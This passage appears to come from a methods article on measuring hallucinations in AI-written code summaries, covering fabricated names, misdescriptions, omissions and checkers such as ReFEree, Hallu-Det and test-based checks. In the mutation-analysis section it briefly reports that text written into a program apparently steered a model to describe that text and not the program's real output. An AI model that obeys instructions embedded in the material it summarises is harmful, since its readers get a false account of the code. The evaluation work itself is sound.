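The percentages printed beside some of the Java figures don't follow from them. For instance, functionality alone is listed as a 12.7% improvement over G-Eval, but its figure of 0.391 is lower than G-Eval's 0.406.

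Names alone are the weakest of the four in both languages. They do almost as well as G-Eval in Python but clearly worse in Java. Even the full method correlates only moderately with human ratings, which is a reason not to treat a single automatic score as the truth about a summary.

The test may overstate how well the name question works, because ChatGPT's deliberate mistakes make name errors far more common in the benchmark than in ordinary summaries. When very few summaries have name errors, a score based on names hardly varies, so it does little to distinguish between them. ChatGPT's instructions for making the mistakes also described the four kinds of error that ReFEree looks for, which gave ReFEree an advantage over G-Eval.

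Much of ReFEree's lead seems to come from the extra definitions. When G-Eval received the same definitions, its correlation rose to 0.418 in Python and 0.463 in Java, where ReFEree's lead shrank to 0.017. To improve a model-based check, an evaluator should probably give the model more of the code before refining the wording of the criteria.

Accuracy figures from such a benchmark need the same caution. ReFEree's verdicts on names agreed with the labels for 92% of the Python sentences. If ordinary summaries have about six sentences each, as the benchmark's do, the 52 name errors in 300 summaries would affect about 3% of the sentences. A checker that misjudged 8% of the sentences would then make more mistakes than there were errors to find.

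### Code that breaks the expected pattern

Models are especially likely to misdescribe code that departs from a familiar pattern. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026), researchers made small changes to programs and asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to summarize them. When they removed the line that increases the index j in a merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, GPT-4 still wrote that the index goes up, as it does in textbook versions. In another case, text written into the program seems to have led the model to describe what the text suggested instead of what the program printed.

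Errors like these matter most to people looking for bugs, since a bug is often a small departure from the expected pattern. A summary of the broken merge sort could lead a reader to miss the bug even if it contained no fabricated names.

The altered code in the Hallu-Eval dataset is of this kind. It raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 2024 model, from 17% to 97%. If the changes kept the program's names, as removing one line usually does, a count of fabricated names might have barely changed.

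Hallu-Det, a detector from the team that built the dataset, first examines the entities in a summary to find explicit hallucinations. For ambiguous cases, it uses rewritten versions of the code that have the same meaning. A true statement about what a method does should stay true when someone renames a variable or rearranges a loop in this way, so a verdict that changes after the rewrite is suspect.

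Hallu-Det reached an F1 of 0.95 on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's summaries. Depending on the mix of code in the test, that score could be remarkable or ordinary. On altered code alone, 97% of the summaries are wrong, so a checker that flagged every summary would have an F1 of 0.98. Flagging every summary would give 0.73 with equal numbers of original and altered pieces, and 0.29 on original code alone.

An evaluator can test summaries on altered code without using the detector. Changing one line in each of 50 functions and reading the new summaries takes a few hours, and there is little room for disagreement because the person who made the change knows what the summary should say. The results show whether a model's summaries describe the code as written or just the usual algorithm, but they can't be used as the error rate on ordinary code.

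### Checking claims and running tests

Dividing a summary into claims catches errors that don't involve a named entity. For example, the getJobID summary contains the false claim that the method connects to a database. A checker can identify this error without deciding whether "the database" is a code entity.

In *Remember Your Trace*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026) use claims to check drafts in MemDocAgent, a system that documents whole repositories. One model splits each draft into claims, and another looks for contradictions between those claims and the finished documentation of related code. The system also scores each draft for accuracy and usefulness, and revises it up to twice if the combined result is too low. Comparing documents catches contradictions between them but misses mistakes they share.

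The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, to check how many of the claims in the finished documentation the code supported. The share was 98.3% for MemDocAgent and 89.8% for DocAgent, both using GPT-5 mini, and 81.5% for the commercial service DeepWiki. These figures come from one model's judgments and were not corrected against a sample checked by humans. They also depend on how the checker divides the text, since "connects to a database and retrieves the ID" could be one claim or two. An evaluator who uses claims needs a written rule for where one ends, like the rule for names.

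For some claims, running the code is better than asking a model to read it. Kang, Milliken and Yoo used tests in 2024 to find inaccurate comments written by language models. To test the getJobID summary, an evaluator could store a job, call the method with the job's name and check whether it returns the correct ID. The method returns −1 instead, which shows that the summary is wrong. Calling getString with a null ResultSet would likewise produce the NullPointerException that Granite-20B's summary gets wrong.

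The main drawback of tests, as Maharaj and colleagues point out, is that they require an environment in which the code runs. Setting one up may take hours for a method that connects to a live database or a payment service. Tests also can't check a statement about a method's business purpose, and if a model writes the tests, a failure may mean the test is wrong. For most evaluations, tests are worth the effort only for a few important claims on which the checkers disagree.

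### Missing information

A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. GPT-4's summaries of altered programs were sometimes so general that they fit both the original and the altered version. These summaries contained nothing false, so checking their names or claims would not detect the problem.

*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common omissions can be. The researchers had Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, summarize 80 bug reports from Mozilla projects. Each summary had three sections: the steps to reproduce the bug, what happened, and what should have happened. Three of the researchers labeled the results and found that 47.9% lacked information and 12.3% contained fabricated content, even though the prompt told the model not to invent anything.

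They present these as percentages of the 80 summaries, but no whole number out of 80 gives 47.9% or 12.3%. The percentages do fit 230 and 59 out of 480, which is the total for 80 reports with three sections and two length limits. The researchers refer elsewhere to shares of "summary segments", so the figures most likely describe sections. The limits were 90 and 180 tokens, which are short enough to force a model to leave things out. Omissions may be less common in code summaries without such a limit.

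Omissions are hard for a trained detector too. Nirujan and colleagues planted errors in bug report summaries and fine-tuned several models to recognize them. The best one identified 95% of the additions but only 38% of the removals.

One way to measure omissions is to reverse the name check and calculate the share of the code's entities that the summary mentions. Bae, Lee and colleagues call this entity coverage. With GPT-5 mini, it was 47% for plain prompting and 100% for RepoAgent, an older documentation system. Yet a model judge scored RepoAgent's output at 0.45 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for plain prompting. High coverage isn't a goal in itself, because a summary that lists every variable has perfect coverage but may be tedious to read.

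They also ran a more demanding test, in which they deleted the body of a function, gave a model the documentation and the function's first line, and asked it to write a new body. With documentation that Qwen3-Coder had written through MemDocAgent, the new code passed the function's tests on the first try 46% of the time. The short docstrings people had written for the same functions did worse. A failure could come from a missing detail, a false one or a weak model writing the code, so the test doesn't isolate omissions. It also favors documentation that spells out the implementation, which many readers of a summary would prefer to skip.

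For a small study, people can check for omissions more simply. Before reading the summary, a checker reads the code and writes down the few facts a user of the function would need, such as what it returns, what it changes and how it can fail. The checker then marks which of these facts the summary includes. For getJobID, the only fact on the list would be that the method always returns −1, which Granite-20B's summary leaves out.

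### When a count of names is enough

A name count misses many errors. Its main advantage is that other people can easily verify it. If an evaluator reports that `jobStatus` is fabricated, anyone with the repository can search for it and confirm the finding in a minute. To confirm that a summary misdescribes `returnBrokenResource`, they would have to read the method, work out when `success` is false, and decide how much precision to expect from a summary.

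A name count is also repeatable, because the matching program always returns the same answer for the same extracted list and index. Model-based checks vary, though ReFEree is fairly steady. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Bae and colleagues measured about 0.9 between runs with different random seeds and 0.73 when they reworded the prompt. G-Eval's agreement across prompts fell to 0.40 in Java. A name count is less repeatable if a language model extracts the names again for every run, so the evaluator should save the extracted list.

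Price is a weaker reason than it used to be for checking only entity names. ReFEree costs about $0.004 per summary with GPT-4.1 mini, so checking 1,250 summaries would cost around $5. The sample checked by people is the expensive part of either method. People need much longer to judge a description than to look up a name, and they will disagree more often about descriptions.

A fabrication rate is enough when an invented name would cause trouble however good the rest of the summary is, as when readers will install the packages or call the functions that the summary mentions. It is also a sensible way for a team that generates documentation automatically to check whether a prompt change made things worse. The team should track the number of real names per summary as well. A name count also works well as a first filter, since an editor can send back a summary with a confirmed fabrication before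 anyone spends half an hour checking its logic.

Counting name errors is not enough to choose between models when readers will rely on the summary instead of the code. Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o mini have similar name errors but differ by 30% in total errors. The count is also not enough for code that is unusual, recently changed or suspected of containing a bug, where a model is most likely to describe what similar code usually does instead of what this code does.

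In those cases, the human check can supply a second rate with modest extra effort, because the checkers already have the summary and the code open. They record each false statement about a real entity, and the evaluator divides the number of misdescribed entities by the number of real ones. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 names were fabricated. If checkers found false statements about 18 of the other 90, the evaluator would report a fabrication rate of 10% and a misdescription rate of 20%, and would separately list false claims that don't include a name, such as the one about the database. If the two rates were added, readers couldn't tell which problem a model has. That matters because a lookup can remove an invented name, but someone has to read the code to correct a false description.
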